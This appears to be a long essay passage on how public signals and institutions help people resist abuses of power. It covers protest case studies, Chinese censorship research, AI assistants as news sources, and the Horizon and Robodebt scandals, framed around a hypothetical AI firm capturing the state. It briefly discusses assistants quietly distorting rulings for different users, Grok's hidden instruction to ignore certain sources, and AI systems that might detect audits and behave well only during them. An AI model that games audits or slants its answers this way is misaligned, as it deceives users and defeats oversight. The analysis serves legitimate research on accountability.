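Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, avoided giving his opponents a stolen election to protest against. After his party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, it passed a new constitution, filled the constitutional court with its own choices, and redrew the electoral districts. In 2014 it again won two-thirds of the seats, with about 45% of the party-list vote. In 2018 owners friendly to Orbán gave several hundred news outlets to a single pro-government foundation. Each step was legal, and none was an obvious signal to rebel. Fearon had worried about this kind of gradual change.

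Courts that Fidesz had filled were also unlikely to provide the signal. But the election still had a known date, and party representatives could watch the vote count. In the terms used earlier, the courts were close to captured, while the election was only weakened.

In early 2024 Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party after Hungary's president pardoned a man who had helped cover up child abuse. He became known through an interview on an independent YouTube channel and then spent two years touring towns and villages. Rallies in places where Fidesz had seemed unbeatable let people see how many of their neighbours shared their doubts, which state television would not have reported. In April 2026 his party, Tisza, won more than two-thirds of the seats under electoral rules that inflated the winner's majority, as they had for Fidesz, and Orbán conceded that night.

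Hungary's election shows that a vote held on unfair terms can still bring people together, provided that the ruler can lose it. Voters risked very little, since a secret vote is far safer than a protest. The result does not show whether Hungarians would have filled the streets if Orbán had refused to leave. He would have conceded whether he feared that they would, thought that officials would not obey him, or never considered staying.

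### Comparing the cases

| Case | Clarity of the transgression | How people learned of it | Those who could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Very clear | The president's own broadcast, livestreams | Many soldiers held back | Martial law ended in hours |
| South Africa, 2016–18 | Disputed | Official report, court cases, leaked emails | The ruling party, eventually | President resigned after two years |
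| Venezuela, 2024 | Very clear | Tallies published online | Security forces stayed loyal | President kept power |
| Hungary, 2010–26 | Gradual and mostly legal | Rallies, independent media | Voters in secret, election officials | Government lost and left |

In both South Korea and Venezuela, the transgression was plain and people could learn of it through channels the government didn't control. The main difference was that soldiers hesitated in South Korea but mostly didn't in Venezuela, so a clear signal wasn't enough there. A firm with automated police would be in a stronger position than Maduro, who still had to keep his generals content.

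South Africa's institutions sent several signals, but the wrong was hard to see and open to dispute. Zuma stayed in office for 15 months after *State of Capture* appeared. A firm that steered a government through contracts, appointments and software would probably look more like the Guptas than like Yoon, and it could make itself very hard to remove in 15 months. South Africa had time because the Guptas' influence grew slowly and much of the state still worked without them.

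Independent channels were important in every case. They were often ordinary things, such as a phone camera, a paper tally, a copied hard drive or a village square. None of these rulers carried most of their opponents' private messages or wrote the answers people got when they asked what was going on, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when one company does both.

We also can't tell from these cases how often institutions succeed. These countries are well known because something dramatic happened in them, while a court ruling that everyone ignored may never have made international news. Ammons cites research in which about half of nonviolent revolutions between 1900 and 2019 failed. South Korea also differs from Venezuela in wealth, alliances and its long experience of democracy, so the soldiers' conduct may have resulted from one of those differences rather than causing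 the outcome by itself.

A single case can more easily disprove a general claim than prove one. Venezuela shows that a government can stay in power even when people all know it stole an election, and South Korea shows that people can act without waiting for judges. But the South Korean case can't show whether the Assembly's vote alone would have made the soldiers leave, because the crowd was also there that night.

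## Field studies of controlled information, from censorship to AI assistants

In Seoul, Caracas and Budapest, opponents of the government could reach the public through channels it didn't control. China's government has far more power over what people read and write online. Researchers have measured how it uses that power, mostly by studying deleted messages. A dominant firm could also distort a message, or pass it on accurately while leaving each person unsure who else had seen it. There is much less evidence about these two tactics.

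### What Chinese censors delete

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested the once common view that Chinese censors mainly deleted criticism of the government. The researchers copied social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors had read them, and checked repeatedly to see which were gone. The censors had removed about 13%, most of them within a day.

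King and colleagues traced 87 bursts of online discussion to the events behind them and compared the share of posts that censors removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events that might bring people together offline, such as a riot or the arrest of a well-known dissident. It was 1 point lower during bursts about government policy and 4 points lower during bursts about other news. Censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

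One of the most heavily censored events was a rush to buy salt in China's Zhejiang province, which had nothing to do with politics. It began after the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, when a rumour spread that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation. Censors also removed every post supporting an environmental campaigner from a local website in Wenzhou, even though the central government backed him. King and colleagues think they did so because he had organised people before.

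Studies of published posts miss those that websites hold back before anyone can see them. To detect this censorship too, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, in which they opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own. Some posts were about events such as a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course, and others were about government policies. On each subject, some posts supported the government and some criticised it. Writing about a protest or similar event made censorship about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, but criticising the government made almost no difference.

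These censors let people learn that others were unhappy but tried to stop them from learning that others were gathering. They behaved more like agents of a ruler who feared coordination than of one who feared unpopularity, who would have had complaints deleted. A dominant firm that copied them after losing a court case might let people complain about the judgment but remove pictures of a crowd outside the courthouse.

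The censors also removed pornography and criticism of themselves. Deleting criticism of censorship makes it harder for people to take missing news into account, because they can't easily tell one another that news is missing.

This censorship took a lot of labour. To see how the system worked, King and colleagues set up their own Chinese social media site, and a software company's staff advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. They inferred that internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. Two-thirds of the sites they studied also used automatic filters, but these mostly matched keywords and were poor at identifying posts about protests, so people had to correct the results. A language model can classify a whole post in context, so a firm using one would probably need far fewer censors, leaving fewer people who might refuse the work or talk about it.

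Neither study could count the posts that people were too frightened to write, so online criticism may have been less free than the deletions suggest.

### Protests that spread in spite of the censors

*Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) examined 13.2 billion posts on Sina Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, and found that censors had left millions of posts about protests online. The 2011 sample excluded Weibo and other short-message services, which may explain part of the difference. The government may also have wanted some of these posts to stay up, because they show it where trouble is starting and which local officials are causing it.

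Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, tested whether such posts helped protests spread by measuring how often people in one city reposted messages from another on unrelated subjects. Closely connected cities might have protests at the same time for other reasons, such as a slump in an industry they share, so the researchers compared their results with how protests had spread between the same cities before Weibo began in 2009.

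Because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the chance of a protest in another within two days by about 34% relative to the average. For strikes, the increase was 21%. Weibo also made large waves of protest more likely. Just before it began, the largest wave in a single week affected cities with about 4% of China's population. Qin and colleagues estimate that by 2013 that share would have been 6% without Weibo and nearly 15% with it. Protests about one cause also set off protests about others, such as corruption and pollution.

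Hardly any of the posts told people where and when to meet, because censors removed such messages. Most described the cause of a protest and the writer's anger. Qin and colleagues suggest that news of a protest elsewhere may show people that the authorities are tolerating protests for the moment, or that officials will find it harder to punish several cities at once. The news may also make people angry. The first two explanations fit the theory that people use public information to judge what they can safely do together, but anger could lead people to protest without any such judgment.

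The researchers took their list of protests from Radio Free Asia, a Washington broadcaster whose reporters might have been more likely to hear about protests that people had posted about. They report that their results hold after accounting for this bias. But the Chinese government tolerates many protests with limited aims, so although the study shows that resistance can spread through a censored network, it doesn't show that resistance can restrain the people in charge.

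A dominant AI firm might have less reason than the Chinese government to leave such complaints online. The government loses useful information when it deletes them, but a firm that could see what millions of people privately asked their assistants would already know what they were angry about.

### Networks and phones outside China

Studies from Russia and Africa also found that people protest more when they are better connected. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines VK, Russia's largest social network, during the 2011 protests against election fraud. VK's founder started it while studying in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were the first to use it. VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to his university in those years than in the years just before or after. The researchers used this chance variation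 to separate the network's effect from other differences between cities.

"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" found that a 10% increase in VK users made a protest 4.6% more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. VK also slightly raised support for the government, so it probably did more to help existing opponents act together than to create new ones.

Cities had fewer protests when their residents were more evenly split between VK and Facebook. This suggests that rival channels may not be enough to protect people from a dominant firm. A rival can carry news that the firm hides, but people scattered across several services may have no single place where they can all see each other. They need both a way around the firm and a channel that most of them share.

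Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, found that mobile phone coverage in Africa led to more protest during economic downturns. People with phones responded more strongly to the downturns and to their neighbours' protests. As far as the study shows, the phone companies carried people's calls without trying to stop them from organising.

A network can tell people when a protest starts, how badly the government is behaving, and how many others will come. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that studies like these measure all three effects together. Only the last is about coordination, so they designed an experiment to isolate it.

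### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

Hong Kong's democrats used to march every year on 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni and colleagues asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to. The true share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a randomly chosen two-thirds of the 1,234 students in the experiment. Two weeks afterwards, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

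The news led students who had guessed too low to raise their forecast of how many would actually march by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high to lower theirs by about 9.5. The first group became less willing to march and the second more willing, the opposite of what we would expect if marching were like the stag hunt. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

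| Student's earlier guess | Marched after hearing the true figure | Marched without hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Only 37 students marched, so these percentages would have changed a lot if a few students had decided differently. The drop in the first row could fairly easily be due to chance, though the rise in the second row is much less likely to be. The researchers also relied on students to say truthfully whether they had marched. They had some reason to trust these answers, because students in an earlier part of the study had openly admitted to other views that the authorities disliked, such as support for independence.

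Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might avoid a large march. If it will succeed without them, they can benefit without giving up their day. Students also thought a larger march was more likely to bring a crackdown. People who want to show their friends how committed they are can do so better at a small one.

This is a serious problem for the theory that people resist when they expect others to, which many models assume without testing. In the regime-change game, for example, only those who attack gain when the regime falls. Real citizens who stay at home may benefit just as much from a better government, so they are tempted to free-ride, as the students in Ackert and colleagues' groups were.

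If people commonly behave like these students, a court ruling that makes everyone expect a huge protest could reduce turnout. A firm that wanted a small protest might exaggerate how many people planned to come.

But the march was an annual event in a long campaign, in a city that still protected speech and assembly at the time. Missing it one year would not have ended the movement, and nobody expected it to bring down the government. Cantoni and colleagues think that people are more likely to want company in a single confrontation that will end with a dictator's fall or the movement's defeat. The night of martial law in Seoul was much closer to that kind of confrontation. The students also learned individually that most of their classmates would stay at home, so the experiment can't show how people respond when they all hear together that a very large number will act.

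### Free access that few people used

Rival channels also help only if people use them. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free software for bypassing China's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. A summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, reports that fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used the software to read foreign news.

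Other students also got newsletters about foreign websites and small payments for answering quizzes about the news. Their average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. The newsletters and payments stopped after four months, but students who had started reading foreign news because of them kept reading it. They seem to have ignored foreign news earlier because they underestimated its value, not because they were afraid or indifferent to politics. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need somebody to tell them where to look.

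Reading uncensored news led these students to know more about protests in Hong Kong, expect less of China's economy and report 21% less trust in the government. It also made them 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. If they left, they could do little to help neighbours who needed more people at a protest.

Students also passed on little of the news to their roommates. When one student was actively reading foreign sites and knew about a censored event, a roommate who wasn't reading them was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang put this modest effect into a model of how news spreads and concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people had free access to an open internet.

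A dominant firm may therefore not need to block its rivals. If its assistant comes with people's phones and answers most questions well enough, few people will look elsewhere for a court judgment they don't know exists. A well-known judgment date gives them a reason to look, as the quizzes did for the students.

### News from AI assistants

AI assistants were still a minor source of news in mid-2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey covering 48 countries and territories, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used them for news each week. Use has probably grown since, but these figures are far below the share a firm would need to keep a court ruling from most of a country.

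In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested how well assistants reported the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often missing or misleading sources. They also found major factual errors in 20% of the answers. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after he had died and the cardinals had elected his successor.

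Better models have replaced the ones in that test, so the rates may well be lower now. Nothing in the study suggests that the companies meant to mislead anyone, but accidental errors can still damage a public signal. If an assistant tells Ann that a court struck down a law and tells Ben that it struck down half of it, they no longer share a view of the ruling. Newspapers make mistakes too, but all their readers see the same mistake, and one of them can write in to correct it.

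Outsiders can ask an assistant their own questions, but only the company knows what the assistant told everyone else. In *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) report on interviews with 40 people who work on AI and democracy, mostly in the United States. Many worried about the erosion of shared truth, and independent measurement emerged as one priority. These are informed opinions, not findings about what assistants have done, but they suggest why there is so little evidence.

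### Persuasion and ranked feeds

An assistant could also report a ruling accurately and then talk people out of acting on it. Hackenburg and co-authors reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because people gave something up. But giving money to a cause is much safer than defying a government. Someone who distrusts the firm may also discount what its assistant says about a case against the firm.

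Social media companies already influence opinion by choosing the order of posts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 American users of X. For seven weeks, a random half saw posts in the order the company's algorithm chose, and the others saw them in chronological order. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some issues, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching away.

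During the 2024 American election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder X feeds without the company's help. When people saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, their feelings towards that party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of these posts had the opposite effect. A two-point change is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

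These experiments are relevant to the problem of partisans who dismiss a ruling because of who made it. A company that ranks people's news could make Ben slightly more suspicious of prosecutors and judges long before any judgment against it. Neither experiment shows that X tried to do this, and users in both could still read newspapers and talk to their friends. The researchers also measured what people thought, not what they believed others had seen, so Ova's argument that personalised feeds leave people without a public signal remains a prediction from a model.

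None of these studies tested whether an AI assistant can stop a court ruling from rallying people. Researchers could test this around an important judgment with a known date. They could give one group of volunteers the same summary of the ruling, and tell them all that it was the same, while an assistant worded the summary differently for each person in a second group. They would then ask the volunteers what they expected their neighbours to do, and record who turned up to a lawful demonstration.

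### Refusals and sudden changes

Some companies already have to build a government's restrictions into their models. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The DeepSeek and Baidu models refused about a third, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

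A refusal is at least easier to notice than an omission or a confident false answer. Users outside China can compare these answers with those of American models. Inside China, the government blocks most foreign services, so people would first have to want to look for other information. The students in Chen and Yang's study mostly didn't look until they were paid to.

The clearest examples of a company changing what its assistant told people come from Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who hadn't asked for approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company said that someone had changed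 Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing them. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the posts and apologised.

In each case, people noticed the distortion quickly and made the company respond. Grok answers many questions in public on X, so people could see that others were getting the same strange replies. In private conversations, each user might have taken them for an isolated fault. People could also check Grok's answers against rival assistants and journalism, and what Grok said was often absurd.

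The public knows only about the changes that somebody caught. A company that made its assistant slightly more doubtful about one court would give users far less to notice, especially if the assistant gave each of them a different reason for doubt. Publishing the assistant's instructions helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare versions. But a company can also change the assistant's answers by training it differently, which leaves the instructions unchanged.

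## What automated administration has done to detection and redress

Public bodies have used software for decades to decide who owes them money and whom to take to court. In Britain and Australia, such software, none of which would now pass for AI, helped officials wrongly accuse very large numbers of people. Both countries had free elections, independent judges and a free press, so the two scandals show how well people notice wrongs done through a computer, and how well courts put them right, under fairly favourable conditions.

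### Horizon

The British state owns the Post Office, but self-employed postmasters run most of its branches under contract. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by a retired judge, found that some Fujitsu employees knew it could do this before the system went into use. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

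The Post Office made postmasters pay for the apparent losses. From 2000 to 2013 it also prosecuted them itself in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as proof of theft or false accounting. English courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon.

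An honest court could therefore endorse the software. In 2007 Lee Castleton, a postmaster who couldn't afford a lawyer, defended himself in the High Court over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge concluded that Horizon was working properly, and Castleton went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. Other postmasters who heard about the case had good reason not to contest their own shortfalls in court.

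Guilty pleas hid the problem too. The inquiry thinks lawyers would have told many postmasters that a theft conviction probably meant prison and that a plea to false accounting probably didn't. To everyone else, a guilty plea seemed to confirm the figures. Another 50 to 60 people escaped conviction, but their acquittals usually got much less publicity than convictions.

Many postmasters later testified that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Their neighbours often didn't help because they believed the charges. Some postmasters faced abuse in the street and moved away. In Weingast's game, both citizens see the leader rob Ann, but the neighbours in Ben's position thought the postmasters had stolen the money.

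Postmasters had complained almost from the start, and in 2009 some of them formed an alliance. About 555 eventually sued the Post Office together. In 2019 High Court judge Peter Fraser accepted their main arguments in two judgments, one about their contracts and one about Horizon's faults. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which paid for the lawsuit.

The judgments showed that Horizon's figures were unsafe as evidence, but each conviction stood until an appeal court quashed it. By the end of 2023, courts had overturned only about 100. From 1 to 4 January 2024, ITV broadcast a drama about the case, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. On 10 January the prime minister promised a law to overturn the remaining convictions together, and Parliament passed it in May. The law covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland soon passed its own.

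The drama revealed little about Horizon that the judge hadn't found four years earlier. But millions of people watched it on the same four nights, and every member of Parliament knew their constituents were talking about it. This resembles the soap opera that affected villagers only when they heard it together. Shared viewing may not have made the difference, though, because many viewers were angry at learning about the scandal for the first time, and a general election was due within a year.

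Private messages also had a large effect on a different kind of decision, whether to claim compensation. Between October and December 2024 the Post Office sent 18,528 letters to current and former postmasters about a fixed payment of £75,000 for people who had covered false losses with their own money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reports thousands of new claims since then. The size of the offer must explain some of them, but many people had evidently not claimed despite the judgments and the drama. A letter can be enough to prompt a claim because the payment doesn't depend on how many others apply.

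In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton, admits that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". The Post Office lost in court over Horizon, a supplier's software, but still depended on a version of it years later, when the inquiry reported in July 2025. The inquiry was no longer sure that this version was as reliable as it had assumed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a faulty calculation. Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

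Suppose Ann earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns her $1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system then records her as having failed to declare $13,000 over her 13 fortnights on benefits.

The benefits agency, Centrelink, had compared its records with the tax office's since 2001. If a person couldn't explain a difference, staff used to ask the employer or bank for the fortnightly figures. Robodebt removed the staff who might have noticed an absurd result and called the employer. Centrelink instead treated averaged fortnightly income as correct unless the person could disprove it, often with payslips several years old. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020), the number of debts it could raise rose from around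 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

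Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister's statement that the tribunal rejected income averaging in 424 cases. Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five detailed rulings against it in March 2017. The government didn't change the scheme, and it never appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, a practice the University of Sydney (2023) describes as "gaming" the tribunal. The lower tier didn't publish its decisions, so other people couldn't use them in their own appeals.

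People who complained to Centrelink itself fared no better. Only 1.1% of debts got a formal internal review, and the reviewing officer often used averaging again. Human review does little to correct errors when the reviewer applies the same rule as the computer.

Public criticism was also risky. The 2026 judgment quotes a later royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, which found that the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The commission called this an abuse of power. Leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments also punished people who had challenged them, but without access to their personal files.

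### Paying off the challenger

Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, wanted a court ruling that would apply to everyone. In February 2019 it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, whom Centrelink had billed for $3,725.04. Within a week Centrelink had cut the debt to $602.87. Centrelink later reduced the debt to zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

The government's lawyers had told it in March 2019 that Masterton had good prospects of winning. This advice came to light only through the royal commission, according to Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*, which records an exchange in parliament. The minister who answered said the government had recalculated debts in this way on 76 other occasions.

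The published totals show why this tempted the government. At the average debt of about $4,070, cancelling 77 debts would have cost about $313,000, while a ruling that applied to everyone threatened the $751 million already collected. In Weingast's game the leader pays Ben to stay out of the fight, whereas here the government in effect paid Ann to leave it. Everyone else still owed the money.

Victoria Legal Aid sued again in June 2019 on behalf of Deanna Amato. Centrelink had sent its letters to an address she had left years before, and she learned of her $3,215.38 debt when Centrelink took her tax refund. Averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in question. After she sued, Centrelink asked her employers for payslips and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48. Its calculations, which she obtained later, showed that it had actually underpaid her by more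 than $480.

Centrelink cancelled Amato's debt too, and her case could have ended the way Masterton's seemed likely to. The University of Sydney explains that it survived only because the government wouldn't agree to pay interest on the money it had taken from her. Amato also had a reason to continue that no refund would remove. She told her lawyers she felt bad for the tens of thousands of people who didn't have their help. In this she was like the students who challenged the leader on someone else's behalf.

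About two weeks before the hearing, Centrelink told its staff to stop raising debts from averages alone. The government then conceded the case in a letter to the court, The Canberra Times reported. On 27 November 2019 the court declared that the demand for payment was invalid, because the decision-maker had no material that could have shown Amato owed the money.

This time the ruling helped everyone in the same position. In 2020 the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero and the prime minister apologised, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. Redress for Robodebt did not depend on a television drama, partly because Centrelink held all the debts and could cancel them centrally, whereas only an appeal court or Parliament could clear a British postmaster. It also helped that the government accepted the ruling, because it could have complied only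 in Amato's case and made the other 433,000 people sue.

The difference between 2017 and 2019 fits the theory that a ruling has to be public to have much effect. Few people heard about Carney's decisions, while the court's declaration, which made much the same legal point, became known across the country. Publicity was probably only one of several reasons the declaration had more effect, since a federal court has more authority than a tribunal, and by November 2019 the government was also facing a parliamentary inquiry and a class action.

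### The same scheme before two judges

Amato's case settled the law but did not establish whether ministers and officials had known they were breaking it. The evidence of what they knew was in the government's files.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a class-action settlement of about $112 million. He called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that anyone had actually known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" should usually be preferred to a conspiracy as an explanation.

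In May 2022 Australians elected a new government, which set up the royal commission that August. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) says that the commission issued 180 notices demanding documents and received more than 958,000. Many had never reached the claimants' lawyers, who used them to try to reopen the settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more.

Justice Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. He described the decision to continue the scheme after 2017 as "clearly disreputable", and thought the case that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law was stronger for that period. The scheme hadn't changed between the two hearings, but the claimants could now read the government's documents. They gained access only because of an election, and a firm that had captured the state would presumably try to prevent that kind of election result.

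The parties settled again, so no court has tried that claim. The New Daily (2025) criticised the lack of a trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the royal commission.

Computers are only partly to blame for all of this. People at the Post Office chose to prosecute, and Australian ministers chose to ignore the tribunal. Public bodies also treated people unjustly when they used paper files. Software spread the harm to more people, made the decisions look accurate, and left the victims with nobody who could explain them. We also can't tell from the scandals that came to light how many others didn't.

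In one respect, the software made redress easier. Centrelink had applied one crude rule to everyone, so a single ruling could discredit every debt. A large group of claimants could also bring one case, which would have been much harder if thousands of clerks had each made a different mistake. An AI system that weighed each file separately and wrote a plausible reason for each refusal might leave no common rule to challenge. The firm's lawyers could then argue, perhaps correctly, that every case was different.

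### Where governments use AI

Governments now use AI widely, though mostly for less dramatic work than debt collection. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 uses across American federal agencies in 2024. Schneier and Sanders suspect there are many more, because officials can often start using a model without asking anyone. In 2025 the agency that handles federal purchasing arranged for OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their assistants to other agencies for a dollar a year. At that price agencies have little reason not to try them, but staff who reorganise their work around an assistant may find it hard to give up.

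Most publicly known uses of AI in courts and legislatures are advisory: a person reads what the model wrote and then decides. Schneier and Sanders (2025) give several examples in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* In 2023, a Colombian judge became the first to say publicly that AI had helped with a ruling. In 2024, the American judge Kevin Newsom began asking models about the ordinary meaning of words. That year, a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI, and another two-fifths were considering it.

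Judges may have no duty to disclose that they consulted a model. Schneier and Sanders don't object to judges choosing their own tools, but they worry about one large company's product becoming standard throughout the courts. If that company were a party to a case, even an honest judgment in its favour would look suspicious. A court can't easily bring people together if they suspect its rulings, as the example of Ben and the other party's judges showed.

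Election offices use software for narrower tasks. Some American counties use it to compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with the one on file. Staff normally check the ballots that the software doesn't accept, and many states let voters correct a problem before the count is final. Votes are mostly on paper, so officials can recount a sample by hand without help from the company that made the counting machines. Few benefit claims leave evidence that is so easy to check independently.

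Other systems come closer to executing decisions, which then take effect unless somebody intervenes. American health insurers use algorithms to approve and refuse treatment, including for people on Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. Schneier and Sanders also describe a new Medicare programme that pays companies to use AI to reject wasteful treatment. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. The agency in charge says licensed clinicians must make any final refusal.

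That safeguard depends on how much time and independence the clinicians have. Horizon was formally a record of accounts, and human prosecutors made every decision to charge. Centrelink's first letter only asked people to explain a difference in their income, but a debt followed automatically if they didn't reply. An advisory system becomes an executing one in practice if the person in charge never disagrees with it, or if silence counts as consent.

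Governments have begun to require records and appeals. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people, to monitor it, and to give those affected a way to appeal where appropriate. Senior officials can waive these rules. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, to record events automatically. Organizations that use these systems will have to keep the records for at least six months. Centrelink took Amato's tax refund almost a year after raising her debt, so records kept for only six months would have been gone by then.

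Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that people's rights usually begin only after a system has harmed them. They argue that communities should be able to refuse such systems beforehand. Their legal theory has little evidence behind it so far, but Robodebt shows why waiting is a problem. People could not appeal until they knew they had been wronged, and many believed the letters saying they owed money.

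### When records help the victim

Automated decisions could also make a transgression easier to prove. A clerk who dislikes someone can lose their file without leaving a record, but a computer can record every step. Fujitsu's records of known faults in Horizon became important evidence against the system in the 2019 trial, once the claimants' lawyers had obtained them.

Suppose a permit normally takes 30 days, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a firm's software adds three days to every application from the firm's critics. A critic who waits 33 days has no reason to suspect anything, but someone with all the records could compare critics with similar applicants. The table shows how much the two groups' average waits would typically differ by chance.

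| People in each group | Typical difference by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days |
| 20 | 3.2 days |
| 1,000 | 0.45 days |

A lawyer with 20 clients could not tell the three-day delay from bad luck, but an auditor with 1,000 critics' records would find a difference almost seven times as large as chance would typically produce. Individual victims can't see the wrong, but it is plain to anyone who can examine their cases together, which at first only the firm can do.

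An auditor could also run the same application again with the critic's name removed, which nobody can do with a human clerk. If the answer changed, that would be strong evidence of bias. The auditor would need the exact model and instructions used for the original decision, and computers the firm didn't control. Some systems might recognise a test and behave well during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, reducing their emissions only when the software detected a laboratory test. Auditors should therefore check records of real decisions as well.

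Records are unreliable evidence if the operator can secretly change them. Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. One remedy is to give each applicant a signed copy of the decision and the information behind it. Another is to make the operator publish a short code every day, calculated from all of that day's records, so that any later change to them would produce a different code. Both methods make it harder to alter records undetected after a lawsuit begins, but neither shows that a record was accurate when the system created it.

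The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that a public body have the power to audit them. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions, and that departments have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government. The last recommendation followed from the commission's finding, recounted in the 2026 judgment, that deception by officials had shaped an ombudsman's report on Robodebt, which the minister then used to defend the scheme.

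Getting this sort of access takes compulsion and time. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*, a law firm's summary, reports 226 days of hearings and more than 270,000 documents for Horizon alone. AI could help auditors read such material much faster, but they would need a model from someone other than the firm they were investigating.

Full records also carry a risk. An auditor has to know who the critics are to compare them with other people, and a database linking their names to their permits, benefits and medical claims would be very useful for punishing them. The auditor could keep the list of critics separate and publish only totals, but people would have to trust the auditor with the list. They might reasonably refuse if the firm had any influence over the choice of auditor.
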